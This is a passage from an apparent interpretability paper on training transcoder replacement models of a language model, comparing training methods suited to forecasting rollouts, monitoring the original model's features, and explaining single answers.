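Some compensation may be worth accepting. If a replacement model falls into a loop after 200 tokens, researchers can't use its rollouts to study how it carries a subtotal for 300. Hu and colleagues could test how removing the hesitation features changed their adapted model's answers only because the model could write whole answers. Similarly, in their work on turbulence, van Gastelen and colleagues consider stability worth the extra dissipation.

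The argument is weaker for language models, because the original model can generate the text while researchers read the transcoders' features. Researchers need a stable replacement mainly to test whether the replaced parts can sustain a behaviour by themselves, so how to train the replacement depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | States it encounters in use | Suggested training | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
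| Forecasting long generations | Its own text and activations | On-policy distillation | Rollouts compared with the original's |
| Monitoring the original as it writes | The original's text and activations | Reconstruction on text the original wrote | Accuracy of the chosen features on that text |
| Explaining one answer | The original's activations on one text | Reconstruction, with a penalty on mismatched responses to changes | Interventions in the original |

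**Forecasting** can tolerate compensation as long as conditions stay the same. Compensation becomes risky when researchers want to predict what the original model would do after a modification, such as suppressing a feature. The modification may affect only one of two errors that used to cancel, which would make the forecast wrong for a reason unrelated to the original model.

On-policy training could make monitoring worse, because it uses some of the transcoder's limited capacity on states that only the replacement reaches. Text generated by the original model is better training data than the replacement's text or web documents, because it matches the text the monitor will process.

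Explaining one answer usually involves a local replacement model, which adds the stored errors back. Instability is then not a problem, so training on outputs helps little and may distort the links between features. If the explanation also needs a rollout, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$ is safer because it trains the transcoders to handle altered activations but not to repair earlier errors.

Researchers could also keep two versions of the transcoders, one for rollouts and one for attribution graphs. A good rollout from the first would then be little evidence for a circuit found in the second, so researchers should report which version produced each result and repeat the key interventions in both.
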